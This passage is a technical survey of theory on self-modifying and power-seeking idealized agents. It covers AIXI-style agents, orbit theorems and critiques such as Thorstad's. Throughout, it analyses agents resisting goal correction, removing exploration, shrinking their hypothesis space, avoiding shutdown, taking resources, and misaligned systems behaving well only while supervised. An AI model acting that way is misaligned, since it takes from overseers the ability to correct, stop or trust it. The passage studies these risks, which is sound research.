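At each step, the proof assumes for contradiction that the current policy acts optimally but names a successor that would act badly after some percept. Full support gives that percept a positive probability, so the successor has a lower expected utility than the original policy. Naming the original policy would have avoided this loss, and modification-independence guarantees that it would not have changed the percepts. The choice of successor was therefore not optimal, which contradicts the assumption.

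This result depends on the prior less than most claims about idealized agents do, because the proof never uses the size of any probability. The result holds for an agent that expects traps everywhere and for one that expects none. It also holds under a dogmatic prior if the prior's percept probabilities sum to 1 and its environments are unaffected by the agent's edits. An analyst could replace 99% of the agent's prior with a contaminant that meets the same two conditions, and the agent would still refuse the chess edit if it expected the edit to reduce its reward.

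Hibbard (2012) had earlier proved a weaker result in *Model-based Utility Functions*, that an agent will never change its policy if it changes only for a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues point out that this shows only that some optimal policy does not modify itself. Hibbard's tie-breaking rule would keep even an ignorant agent from modifying itself, because that agent regards all edits as tied. Their own theorem holds however the agent breaks ties, so a realistic agent may swap its code for an equivalent program but never for a worse one.

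### What the agent protects along with its goals

The realistic agent judges successors by its current beliefs as well as its current goals, so it also protects its prior. Ordinary learning doesn't count as a modification, because a policy already specifies what to do after every possible history. Hibbard notes that an agent has to learn a better predictive model from past observations, because it can't recognise one by looking ahead with the model it already has.

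In the two-option problem, the agent's prior gives the trap a probability of 0.02, and trying the untried option is worth 0.833. Suppose a designer who thinks the danger is greater offers a new prior with a trap probability of 0.10. Under that prior, the untried option would be worth only 0.765, so the modified agent would stay with the known option and earn 0.80. By its current prior, the agent expects 0.833 if it refuses the change and 0.80 if it accepts, so it refuses. An agent that started with a trap probability of 0.10 would likewise refuse to adopt 0.02. The first agent refuses so that it can try the untried option and the second so that it can avoid it, and at most one of them is right about the trap.

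Everitt and colleagues worry about the same reasoning in three other cases. If designers specify the original goal incorrectly, the agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If they give the agent a utility function that changes as the agent learns what people value, it has a reason to stop the learning. And if they add exploration to an agent, it may modify itself to stop exploring.

This last case undermines the guarantees of asymptotic optimality. With a trap probability of 0.10, Thompson sampling draws the good environment nine times out of ten, so it will almost certainly try the untried option within a few draws. Under the agent's prior, trying that option has an expected value of about 0.765. If the agent can choose a successor that always takes the known option, it expects to gain about 0.035 per step. The agent removes only the exploration that looks wasteful under its prior,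 since a Bayes-optimal successor would still do any exploration that looks worthwhile. But asymptotic optimality depends on the exploration that the agent removes.

### How much a wrong belief costs

A successor that is optimal according to a false belief may still do badly. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) calculate how badly. They use the plain discounted sum of utilities, so the highest possible value is 1/(1 − γ), or 100 when γ = 0.99.

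Suppose the agent's forecast of the next percept is never further than ε from the truth, measured by total variation distance, after any history and any action. If the agent otherwise optimises perfectly, its loss compared with the best policy is at most

2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)).

To derive this bound, Tětek and colleagues compare the future the agent predicts with the real one. The total variation distance between the two after t steps is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ. Adding up the discounted utility that this difference could affect gives half the bound. The full bound is twice as large because the agent may both overestimate the value of its own plan and underestimate the value of a better one.

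They also derive a bound of 2ε/(1 − γ) for an agent with correct beliefs whose utility function is wrong by at most ε at each step. The table compares the two bounds for γ = 0.99.

| Largest error per step (ε) | Most the agent can lose through wrong beliefs | Most it can lose through a wrong utility function |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 2 | 0.02 |
| 0.001 | 18 | 0.2 |
| 0.01 | 99.5 | 2 |

Wrong beliefs can cause much larger losses because a single unforeseen percept can affect every later step. Even with an error of 1% per step, the agent can lose almost everything.

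The bound is close to the worst possible loss. In one of Tětek and colleagues' examples, the agent receives a reward of 1 per step until something goes wrong, and nothing afterwards. One action is safe and the other fails with probability 2ε, but the agent believes that both fail with probability ε. It is therefore indifferent and may always take the worse action. With ε = 0.001, it would then lose about 17 of a possible 100, compared with a bound of 18. Tětek and colleagues also show that independent random errors can cause a loss within a constant factor of the bound, so the errors don't have to be chosen to harm the agent.

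The loss from wrong beliefs doesn't grow with time, even if the agent keeps modifying itself. Each successor is still exactly optimal under the same slightly wrong belief, so the same bound on the loss applies however long the agent has been running.

Errors of optimisation behave differently. Suppose the agent has the right beliefs but may choose a plan whose value is up to ε below the best. After t steps of possible self-modification, its expected shortfall from that point on can be as large as

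min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ)).

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the agent may give up 1% of the maximum value. Because of discounting, a loss that begins at step t counts for only γ^(t−1) as much when the agent makes its first choice, so losing all reward from about step 460 onward counts as a loss of 1. The agent could therefore accept a chain of successors that act perfectly for 459 steps and then take a worthless action forever. With γ = 0.9 and the same 1% tolerance, the worthless actions could begin after about 45 steps.

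Tětek and colleagues acknowledge that someone who cares only about discounted utility has no reason to object to the deterioration. It matters if designers use discounting only to make planning manageable and still care about what happens after step 460.

Setting ε to zero in the second bound recovers the theorem about realistic agents, with the qualification that equality holds with probability 1. Tětek and colleagues say the original theorem is false without this qualification. But if the belief has full support, every finite sequence of percepts has positive probability, so the qualification should make no difference.

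### Why the bound does not cover a dogmatic prior

The bound on wrong beliefs requires accurate forecasts after every action, including actions the agent never takes. Experience under one policy can't ensure that. A dogmatic prior might give 99% of its weight to an environment that permanently punishes the agent for departing from its policy. The agent then assigns a probability of at least 0.99 to a reward of 0 if it departs. If the true reward is certain to be positive, this forecast is wrong by at least 0.99. For an error of 0.99, the formula gives 198, almost twice the most an agent could lose. As the punishing environment's share of the prior approaches 1, so does the off-policy error.

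The bound is also too loose to be useful for much milder priors. In the two-option problem, an agent that assigns probability 0.06 to a trap stays with the known option. If the untried option is actually good, the agent's forecast for the first try is wrong by 0.06. The formula then gives a bound of 171, while the actual loss is 0.05 per step, or 5 in total. The formula counts the error as if it could recur at every step, although a single try would correct it.

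The ability to modify itself doesn't help a dogmatic agent abandon its policy. A successor that didn't expect punishment would depart from the policy, and under its current prior, the agent expects that departure to lead to disaster. It rejects the successor for the same reason that it never explores.

### Environments that react to changes in the agent's code

Everitt and colleagues describe the modification-independence of beliefs as mainly a technical assumption. They consider it reasonable if nothing outside the agent can respond to its internal changes. For an agent with a universal prior, however, the assumption is a substantial restriction. In their model, the name of the next policy is part of the action, and a program can make percepts depend on any part of an action. A prior over all computable environments therefore includes some that reward or punish the agent for changing its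 code.

This construction is new, but it uses the same mixing method as the dogmatic prior. Suppose that at some step the agent can either accept a particular successor σ or keep its current code. Take a modification-independent base prior with mixture ξ, and add an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ unless the agent refuses σ, after which ν gives a reward of 0 forever.

The formula for the threshold is the same as for a dogmatic prior. A realistic agent accepts the change once ν's share δ of the prior exceeds 1 − V/W, where V is now the value under ξ of handing control to σ, judged by the agent's current goals, and W is the value of refusing.

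For the chess agent, W is 0.6. It accepts a successor worth 0.59 once δ exceeds about 1.7%. It accepts the edit that sets its utility to 1, which leaves it with an expected reward of 0.1, only if δ exceeds 83%. When δ is 99%, it accepts any successor worth more than 0.006. The agent still calculates value realistically and cares only about chess. It gives up its goal because it believes that it would lose almost all the reward it could earn if it refused.

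The environment has to single out σ, because if it punished the agent merely for having unchanged code, the agent could avoid this by switching to an equivalent program with a different name. Once the agent has accepted σ, it cannot learn from later observations whether the threat was real, just as with a dogmatic prior.

A similar environment can punish acceptance, which would make the agent refuse even a harmless replacement. Under some universal priors, the two kinds of threat might roughly cancel because their programs have similar lengths, but the definition of a universal prior doesn't guarantee this. If they don't cancel, the agent's choice can depend on the reference machine.

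Such beliefs can also be accurate. For example, a company might retire any system that refuses an update, and an agent that expected its refusal to make no difference would then be wrong. Goal preservation therefore holds across beliefs that ignore the agent's code, but not across all the beliefs an agent might reasonably have.

### Trusting a successor whose actions are unpredictable

The realistic agent's calculation also assumes that it knows what each candidate successor would do in every situation. A real agent would often want a successor that reasons better than it does, and it could not predict that successor's choices in detail. *Vingean reflection*, an article on the Alignment Forum, defines the term as reasoning about a system, especially one similar to oneself, without being able to predict its exact outputs. In the article's example, people who understood how the chess computer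 Deep Blue searched through possible games could be confident that it was trying to win without knowing which moves it would make.

For an agent that acts only on proofs, a theorem of mathematical logic is an obstacle to this kind of trust. Weaver (2013) explains the problem in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* and credits it to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff. A machine reasons in a formal system S that includes ordinary arithmetic, and it may perform some action only after establishing a sentence A. It builds an assistant that also reasons in S, and the assistant reports that it has proved A.

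The machine now knows that S proves A. To conclude that A is true, it needs the principle "if S proves A, then A". Löb's theorem states that a consistent system of this kind can prove that principle only for sentences it can already prove. The machine therefore has to check the assistant's proof line by line, even though it knows that the assistant reasons exactly as it does. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle. It also applies to the machine's trust in itself, since the machine may have a short proof that a proof of A exists when the proof of A itself is too long to write out.

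Weaver shows that it is not enough to let the machine also act when it proves "S proves A". The machine might prove "either A is true or S proves A" without being able to prove either half. It might also prove that S can verify a condition for each number separately, yet be unable to prove that the condition holds for all numbers. His solution adds the concept of an "assertible" sentence, which roughly means one that has a perfect justification. The extended system can prove that all its theorems are assertible. It avoids contradiction because it has no general rule for inferring A from "A is assertible".

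The obstacle also arises outside arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when they allow sentences that refer to themselves, and proposes two alternatives that avoid the problem. *Working through a small tiling result* avoids the obstacle for a simple program by changing what the program has to prove. The program shows that whenever a successor appears, a proof of that successor's safety will exist, and doesn't need to show in advance that all future successors are safe.

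None of these difficulties comes from the agent's prior over environments. The agent could know everything about the outside world and still be unable to trust its assistant, because it is uncertain about logic. Researchers have tried to represent this uncertainty with something like probabilities. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes one approach, logical induction, in which the agent gives mathematical sentences prices, as if they were stocks, while a slow process of deduction reveals more theorems.

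The prospects are better for agents that reason with probabilities. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) cite Stuart Armstrong's observation that the Löbian obstacle doesn't apply to such agents. They study "tiling", in which an agent's properties persist from one version to the next. Their results concern agents that choose a whole policy in advance by its expected utility and don't reconsider it after each observation.

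*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unsigned paper on a personal website, presents a theorem that an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself if it has a coherent prior and knows all the logical consequences of its beliefs. The theorem holds for any coherent prior, but it assumes that modifying oneself to take a certain action later has the same expected utility as simply taking that action later. An environment that reacts to the agent's code would violate this assumption, which plays the same role as modification-independence.

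The unsigned paper tries to drop the assumption that the agent knows all logical consequences. It argues that an error in one key assumption can increase the agent's preference for modifying itself by at most the size of that error, and that the average error disappears as the agent learns. The result still needs conditions on how actions in different situations affect one another. Requiring the agent to explore is one way to avoid these conditions, but a realistic agent may have a reason to remove such a requirement.

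### Edits that change what the agent can learn

Changes to the agent's code can also affect which hypotheses it can consider. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) describes a "utility-learning tension", in which an edit can improve performance on the evidence so far but expand the set of models the agent can reach so much that guarantees about learning no longer hold. Under these guarantees, a number of examples fixed in advance is enough for learning, whatever process generates the data. They require a limit on the complexity of the reachable models.

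This result has little direct bearing on AIXI, which already considers every computable environment. Its prediction guarantee depends on the prior weight of the true environment, so no fixed number of observations is enough for all environments. Edits that remove hypotheses are a greater concern for a Bayesian agent. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026) argues that a self-modifying system may shrink the set of hypotheses it can represent, or become less sensitive to correction, while still performing well. Human feedback would then no longer change its behaviour in any general way.

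An idealized agent gains nothing by deleting a hypothesis if computation uses no resources. If computation does use resources, deleting a hypothesis can be worthwhile. Suppose the agent deletes a hypothesis with weight w and then acts optimally on the rest. By its original prior, it loses at most w in expected value, on a scale from 0 to 1, because its new policy can be worse only if the deleted hypothesis is true. Saving resources worth slightly more than one millionth on that scale would therefore justify deleting any single hypothesis with a weight of one in a million or less.

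If that hypothesis is true, no amount of evidence can restore it, because Bayes' rule never raises a weight of zero. Under the usual universal prior, that saving would be enough to delete any one environment whose shortest description is at least 20 bits long, which is all but a small number of them. The reference machine determines which environments have descriptions short enough to avoid deletion.

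## Whether the agent seeks power

An agent that protects its goals may also want the means to achieve them. Omohundro's 2008 argument covered surviving and acquiring resources as well as protecting goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised it into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain means because they are useful for a wide range of final goals.

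Researchers who have tried to prove this thesis mostly vary the analyst's distribution over goals and keep the agent's beliefs fixed. In their models, the agent knows exactly how its environment responds to each action.

### What the orbit theorems count

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. A goal in their model is a reward function R, which gives each of a finite number of states a reward, and D is the analyst's distribution over reward functions. The power of a state s is

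POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(R, s) − R(s)],

where E averages over reward functions drawn from D, and V*(R, s) is the largest discounted sum of rewards the agent could collect starting from s. (This sum is not normalised.) Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the state the agent already occupies, and the factor in front converts the remainder to a reward per step.

Suppose that under D, every state's reward is an independent, uniform draw between 0 and 1. A dead end then has a POWER of 1/2, the average of a single draw. A state where the agent can choose between two permanent outcomes has a POWER of 2/3, because the larger of two draws averages 2/3. With three outcomes, POWER is 3/4.

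A different D can reverse this order. If the analyst is certain that the agent wants only to sit in the dead end, the dead end has the most POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore consider all the permutations of a distribution, which are the ways of reassigning its rewards among the states, and call them its orbit.

Their theorem compares two actions that lead to separate parts of the environment. Suppose that swapping certain pairs of states matches everything the agent could do after the first action with something it could do after the second. Then, for any distribution D, at least as many permutations of D make the second action more likely to be optimal as favour the first. Leaving ties aside, at least half of the permutations favour the second action, which keeps more outcomes open. The proof swaps the rewards of the paired states, which turns every distribution that favours the first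 action into one that favours the second and never turns two distributions into the same one.

A related theorem covers agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. If shutdown is a state the agent cannot leave, and the agent could instead settle permanently in any of several other states, most permutations of any reward function make it optimal to avoid shutdown. The theorem describes where the agent ends up but doesn't specify how it gets there.

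An action that leads to more POWER isn't always more likely to be optimal. In one of Turner and colleagues' counterexamples, one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3. When rewards are drawn uniformly, the second action is still optimal with probability 2/3, because going through the higher-POWER state is a detour for most reward functions.

### The three-outcome example

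An agent can go left, which leads to outcome A, or right, which lets it choose between B and C. The analyst considers each outcome equally likely to be the one the agent wants most. The agent therefore goes right with probability 2/3.

The designers may have tried to build an agent that wants A, so we might give weight ε to the certainty that A is best and weight 1 − ε to this distribution. The probability of going right is then (1 − ε) × 2/3, which is below 1/2 once ε exceeds 1/4. Adding outcomes on the right raises this threshold, but never above 1/2.

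| Outcomes available on the right | Probability of going right if all outcomes are equally likely to be best | Value of ε above which left is more likely |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 25% |
| 10 | 91% | 45% |
| 100 | 99% | 49.5% |

The agent probably goes left if the designers have a better than even chance of making it want A, no matter how many outcomes are available on the right.

The orbit theorem is consistent with this. Suppose the analyst assigns probability 0.9 to A being best and 0.05 each to B and C. The agent then goes left with probability 0.9. This distribution has three different permutations, one for each outcome that could receive the 0.9. The theorem holds because two of the three favour going right, but the analyst's own distribution is the one that favours going left.

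The theorem covers every distribution over goals, but its conclusion is about the distribution's orbit as a whole, not each distribution in it. The conclusion carries over to the analyst's own distribution if permuting the states leaves that distribution unchanged, as with independent draws from a single source. It also carries over to distributions close enough to such a case, and the example shows how to calculate how close they must be. It can be false for a strongly skewed distribution.

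Counting the permutations of a reward function can't show how likely each one is. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they give every member of an orbit equal weight and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They add that a goal with no incentive for harmful power-seeking may still be hard to specify.

### Taking resources from a region the agent doesn't care about

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) does not require a distribution over goals. Its model divides the universe into regions. The agent's actions in each region can use up or produce resources, which the agent can spend in any region. Its utility is the sum of separate utilities for each region's final state. The agent knows all the rules and picks the best overall plan.

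Suppose the agent is indifferent to one region, and some plan there yields new resources without using up any the agent started with. If those resources allow a better result elsewhere than the agent could achieve without them, every optimal plan takes resources from the region. An agent that cares about the region still takes resources from it if the gain elsewhere exceeds Δ, the largest difference the region's state can make to the agent's utility. With a gain of 0.05, the agent takes resources if Δ = 0.04, but the theorem does not determine what the agent does if Δ = 0.06.

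In their toy "Bit Universe", every region has m bits, each of which is 0, 1 or burned. The agent can burn a bit to gain a unit of energy, or spend a unit to flip a bit, and it wants as many ones as possible in the regions it cares about. If it doesn't care about a region and the other regions together start with at least m zeros, it burns every bit in that region except possibly one. If it does care about a region, it leaves at most one zero there and flips or burns the others. Inhabitants who wanted a particular pattern of zeros and ones would probably lose it in either case.

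This conclusion holds for every goal that meets the condition, so contaminating the analyst's distribution changes only how many agents it applies to. The assumptions about the environment are weaker. Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that exact maximisation makes the agent more or less omniscient, and that their model includes other agents only if the main agent can predict them. They also accept that an agent would trade with people if it gained more from trade than from force. How much the agent would lose to resistance depends on its surroundings, and no theorem about goals can settle that.

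### Agents produced by training

Power-seeking tendencies don't depend on perfect optimisation either. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) studies any decision procedure with an adjustable parameter, such as a utility function or the reward used in training. In its Pac-Man example, the three outcomes are death, eating a cherry and eating an apple. If death has utility 10, the cherry 5 and the apple 0, a maximiser chooses death. Swapping the utility of death with that of either fruit makes it choose to live.

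Every utility function that leads to death thus has two rearrangements that lead to survival. Turner and Tadepalli prove that if each parameter setting leading to one set of outcomes has n rearrangements that lead to another set, and no two settings share a rearrangement, then every orbit contains at least n times as many settings that lead to the second set. Even a procedure that picks outcomes at random is more likely to survive, since two of the three outcomes involve survival. A procedure that always chooses death is an exception because changing its parameter doesn't change its choice. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) summarizes the quantitative result as a greater proportion of settings leading to power-seeking as the power at stake increases. That proportion, like the percentages in the table above, gives every setting equal weight.

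Turner and Tadepalli also warn that an agent trained on a reward function may not pursue that reward. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, address this by defining a "training-compatible goal set", which contains all goals consistent with the rewards in training. They assume that the agent learns a goal from this set and then faces a new situation in which it can shut down or avoid shutdown. Under further simplifying assumptions, they prove that the agent is likely to avoid shutdown.

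The set of goals compatible with training resembles the identified sets in the economic models of Giacomini and Kitagawa. Training rewards can rule out some goals, but they can't distinguish between goals that agree in every training situation and differ elsewhere. In the three-outcome example, if training never involves A, B or C, every ranking of them is compatible with training. Equal weights on the rankings give a probability of 2/3 for going right. If the training method instead puts 60% of the weight on goals that rank A highest, the agent probably goes left. More training of the same kind would not show which weights are correct, so the prediction depends on how training methods choose among compatible goals.

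### Gallow's randomly sampled desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow specifies a probability distribution over desires and asks what a rational agent would then probably do. Under this distribution, every possible world has the same expected desirability to the agent, and the uncertainty is symmetric around that average. How much the agent likes some worlds is independent of how much it likes others. The worlds include the agent's own actions, so the agent may care about how an outcome came about.

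In a one-off choice between two acts, these assumptions make each act equally likely to be the better one. For example, an agent choosing between calculating digits of π and seizing resources is equally likely to prefer either. With n acts available, the agent chooses each with probability at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹.

Gallow does find some biases. If the analyst's uncertainty about the utility of each world follows the same normal distribution, the agent is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. The spread of the analyst's uncertainty about an act's expected utility is proportional to the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities of its results. That square root is 1 for an act with a certain result and about 0.71 for an act with two equally likely results. An act with a wider spread is more likely to be the best of three or more, and also more likely to be the worst. The effect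 can be small. In Gallow's example with three acts, the chances of being chosen are about 38%, 33% and 29%.

In a sequence of choices, the agent tends to preserve its desires and keep further choices available. Suppose it can either keep its present desires and later choose a or b, or adopt new desires that will make it choose a. It is comparing one world with the better of two others, so the probability that it keeps its desires is above 1/2. If the analyst has the same uncertainty about all three worlds, the probability is 2/3, and the problem has the same structure as the three-outcome example.

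A bias toward further choices can make an agent more likely to risk death. Gallow imagines an agent that can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Most of the available plans begin by playing, so an agent that commits to a plan at the start is, other things being equal, much more likely to play than to take the safe option.

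Gallow also argues that agents won't necessarily pursue power just because they would benefit from having it. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because it would take time and he might fail. A small loss of utility from going right can also reverse the prediction in the three-outcome example. Suppose the utilities of A, B and C are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and going right reduces the agent's utility by c. The probability of going right is then 2/3 − c + c³/3, which falls below 1/2 once c exceeds about 0.17.

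The assumption of independent desires matters as much as the cost. If B and C are so alike that the agent always values them equally, having both as options adds nothing, and the agent is as likely to go left as right. Gallow concludes that the biases give at best weak support to the claim that a superintelligent agent would probably cause an existential catastrophe.

### When one position is more powerful than another

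Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, makes weaker assumptions about goals. The agent moves through a decision tree with finitely many choices and chance events and maximises the expected utility of the final outcome. Tarsney's distributions over utility functions are symmetric and regular. Symmetry means that swapping the utilities of outcomes never changes the probabilities, and regularity means that no region of possible utility functions is ruled out. The probability that the agent is indifferent among all outcomes is zero. The utilities of different outcomes can be correlated.

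He distinguishes three strengths of convergence in a choice between two positions. Convergence is weak if, under every such distribution, the agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position as the other, strict if the agent is always more likely to choose it, and absolute if the agent always chooses it with probability 1. An agent's power is the range of lotteries, or probability distributions over outcomes, that it can bring about.

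| What makes the first position more powerful | Strength of convergence |
|---|---|
| It offers every lottery the second offers, and others besides | Strict |
| From every lottery the second offers, it allows small shifts of probability in any direction | Absolute |
| It offers every lottery the second offers after some relabelling of outcomes, and others besides | Weak |
| It allows small shifts in any direction from every lottery the second offers after relabelling | Strict |

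In the three-outcome example, the option on the right is more powerful in the sense of the third row. That row guarantees only weak convergence, but here symmetry alone gives a probability of exactly 2/3. In other cases, offering extra lotteries doesn't make an option more likely to be chosen. Suppose that going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, while going down offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). An agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 goes up, and one with the opposite preference goes down, so going up and going down are equally likely.

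Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict behaviour under all of these distributions. Suppose there are ten outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, and the other nine are then equally likely. In another, it can raise any one outcome's probability to 1/4, leaving 1/12 for each of the rest. An agent that is content with every outcome but one prefers the first position, where its expected utility is 1 rather than 0.92. An agent that cares about only one outcome prefers the second, where its expected utility is 0.25 rather than 0.11.

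A symmetric distribution is compatible with either kind of agent, since the analyst may have no idea which outcome is the special one. A regular distribution can also assign a probability arbitrarily close to 1 to either kind. The prediction therefore depends on whether agents tend to be easy or hard to please, and it can reverse even if the analyst remains neutral between outcomes.

Near-absolute power is different because an agent that has it can bring about almost any outcome with near certainty, and so can come close to the best possible result for any goal. Tarsney argues that most agents would find it tempting unless their prospects were already good or seeking it had major drawbacks. If the agent's best outcome is worth 1 and a failed attempt at power leads to an outcome worth 0, the attempt is worthwhile when its chance of success exceeds the value of not trying. If not trying leaves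 ten outcomes equally likely, an agent that cares about only one of them needs a chance above 10%, while an agent content with nine of them needs a chance above 90%.

Tarsney expects the thesis to predict much less in a world where many parties hold power, none can hope for anything like total control, and seeking it is risky. He also leaves open how often one agent's power comes at another's expense. In his example, friends ordering a pizza would each accept any toppings another suggested, so each has absolute power over the order.

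### From keeping options open to disempowering humanity

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the theorems don't establish what arguments about existential risk require. Those arguments depend on agents being likely to pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. It is much easier to show that power would help with many goals. For example, money would help with many of Thorstad's own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

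He objects that Turner and colleagues' results bear mainly on shutdown. If an agent already aims at something that would disempower humanity, a tendency to resist shutdown explains why people couldn't easily stop it, but not why it would have that aim. Turner and colleagues do conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. Benson-Tilsen and Soares show how this could happen with an agent that is indifferent to people rather than hostile, but only in a model where taking the resources is a net gain for the agent.

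Thorstad's next objection is about how to count states. He proposes replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move between but never leave. Each state might correspond to an internal process such as counting sheep. By the logic of the orbit theorems, most goals would lead the agent into Dreamland, so engineers could remove the danger by adding a Dreamland. But if the agent would see all of Dreamland's states as much the same, the number of states is a poor guide to its choices, including in the original shutdown argument.

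In the three-outcome example, splitting A into ten versions lowers the probability of going right from 2/3 to 2/12. A defender of the theorems can reply that analysts should group states that are equally desirable under every plausible goal. This is sensible, but it requires an assumption about which goals are plausible. Choosing a reference machine raises a similar problem.

The most important objection for robustness is that permutations are a poor guide to what an agent could easily have wanted. Thorstad values helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two values gives a permutation of his preferences, but not one he could easily have had. Adding blackmail and murder increases the number of permutations that favour crime without making him any more likely to commit a crime. He expects a superintelligent agent with reasonable training to be similarly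 unlikely to hold most permutations of its values.

Several replies argue, without relying on counting, that training makes dangerous goals likely. One is Krakovna and Kramar's restriction to training-compatible goals. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that training could reinforce dangerous goals. A system with misaligned aims may behave well as long as it expects supervisors to penalise bad behaviour, and the high reward it earns then strengthens those aims. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) concedes that people who try to train systems not to seek power might not find it very hard. It still predicts that, by default, systems that plan strategically in pursuit of problematic objectives will have incentives to seek power.

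Thorstad cites an exchange in which he asked OpenAI's language model GPT-4o whether it would infect people with tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused. The refusal is evidence that the model understands the moral objection, but it is weaker evidence about the model's goals. Thorstad himself notes that announcing its plans would not help a system that aimed to disempower humans.

The dispute is largely about the size of ε. If training makes the agent want A with probability well above one half, Thorstad is right that the remaining permutations hardly matter to the prediction. But even if the agent will probably go left, the remaining risk may be unacceptable. Tarsney remarks that even a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about.

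### What the agent believes about gaining power

An agent that doesn't know its environment may not recognise which states give it the most power. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which going left leads to two outcomes that are both easy to find. Going right leads to three, but two of these each require one particular action out of an astronomically large number. A fully informed agent has more POWER on the right. An agent that learns by trying actions at random will almost certainly never discover the two hidden outcomes, so in practice it has more control on the left. They therefore also define POWER relative to the best policy the agent knows. With uniform rewards, the agent's POWER in the starting state is 1/2 while it acts at random, 3/4 once it can reach the three easy outcomes, and 5/6 if it can reach all five.

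False beliefs can reverse the prediction. Consider an agent with a fixed goal that values A at 0.5, B at 0.9 and C at 0.3. If it knows its environment, it goes right and chooses B. Now suppose its prior, like a dogmatic prior, assigns probability δ to an environment that permanently punishes going right. The agent then goes left to A if δ exceeds 1 − 0.5/0.9, or about 44%. If it valued A at 0.85, a probability of 5.6% would be enough.

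If going right stands for acquiring resources, the agent doesn't acquire them, even though its goal hasn't changed and more resources would help. A prior under which going left is punished has the opposite effect and can make even an agent that wants A go right.

The analyst can combine both kinds of uncertainty. If the utilities of A, B and C are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the probability of going right is (2/3)(1 − δ). This is below 1/2 when δ exceeds 1/4, and below 1% when δ = 0.99.

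For an agent that maximises a reward signal, the punishing environment only has to withhold reward. An agent with goals about the world is harder to deter, because the punishment has to be something it dislikes. Suppose the agent believes that going right leads, with probability δ, to a fourth outcome whose utility the analyst also draws uniformly between 0 and 1. It then goes right with probability 2/3 − δ/6, which never falls below 1/2, since some agents would welcome the fourth outcome. The prediction reverses for most goals only if the agents believe that going right leads to something they in particular dislike.

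In *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) argue that universal agents seek power even when doing so doesn't immediately increase their reward. Empowerment is the largest possible mutual information between an agent's actions and what follows them. It roughly measures how many distinguishable futures the agent can choose between. In a deterministic world, it is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. In the three-outcome example, empowerment is 0 bits after going left and 1 bit after going right.

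They work with Self-AIXI, the variant of AIXI that predicts its own actions, and define

variational empowerment = empowerment − mismatch,

where the mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimal policy and the agent's prediction of its own policy. Citing earlier work on Self-AIXI's convergence, they state that the mismatch goes to zero as the agent learns. From this they infer that the agent maximises variational empowerment, and that AIXI does too.

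The inference doesn't follow, because only the mismatch term changes in the argument. Empowerment depends on the agent's situation, and Hayashi and Takahashi don't show that the agent moves to situations where its empowerment is higher. For example, under a dogmatic prior for going left, the optimal policy is to go left. An agent that has learned to predict this has no mismatch, but its empowerment stays at 0 bits.

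The convergence result doesn't exclude such a prior, because it compares values in the agent's own mixture. Hayashi and Takahashi also write that AIXI eventually behaves optimally in any environment with positive prior weight, but Orseau's theorem on exploration contradicts this. To show that a universal agent seeks empowerment, they would need to show that its prior predicts more reward where the agent can reach more futures, and some universal priors predict less reward there.

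## Whether the agent avoids death and accepts shutdown

An agent that has stopped running can't use power or pursue goals, so arguments for power-seeking usually include survival among the things an agent will seek. AIXI's definition allows for the agent to stop, because its class of environments includes some whose percept probabilities sum to less than 1, known as semimeasures. For example, if only two percepts can follow an action, with probabilities 0.60 and 0.39, the missing probability is 0.01.

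Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, read the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies at that step. A policy chooses each action in response to a history that ends with a percept, so if no percept arrives, the policy has nothing to respond to and the interaction ends. AIXI has to consider semimeasures because no algorithm can pick out the programs whose probabilities always sum to 1. For this reason, Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, doubt that the missing probability reflects a real danger of death and suggest reading it as ignorance.

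### Why death counts as a reward of 0

Martin and colleagues prove that an agent values death exactly as it would value a state that gives a reward of 0 forever. Value is the sum of rewards received, and the agent receives none after death. Designers who don't specify a reward for death therefore unintentionally set it to 0.

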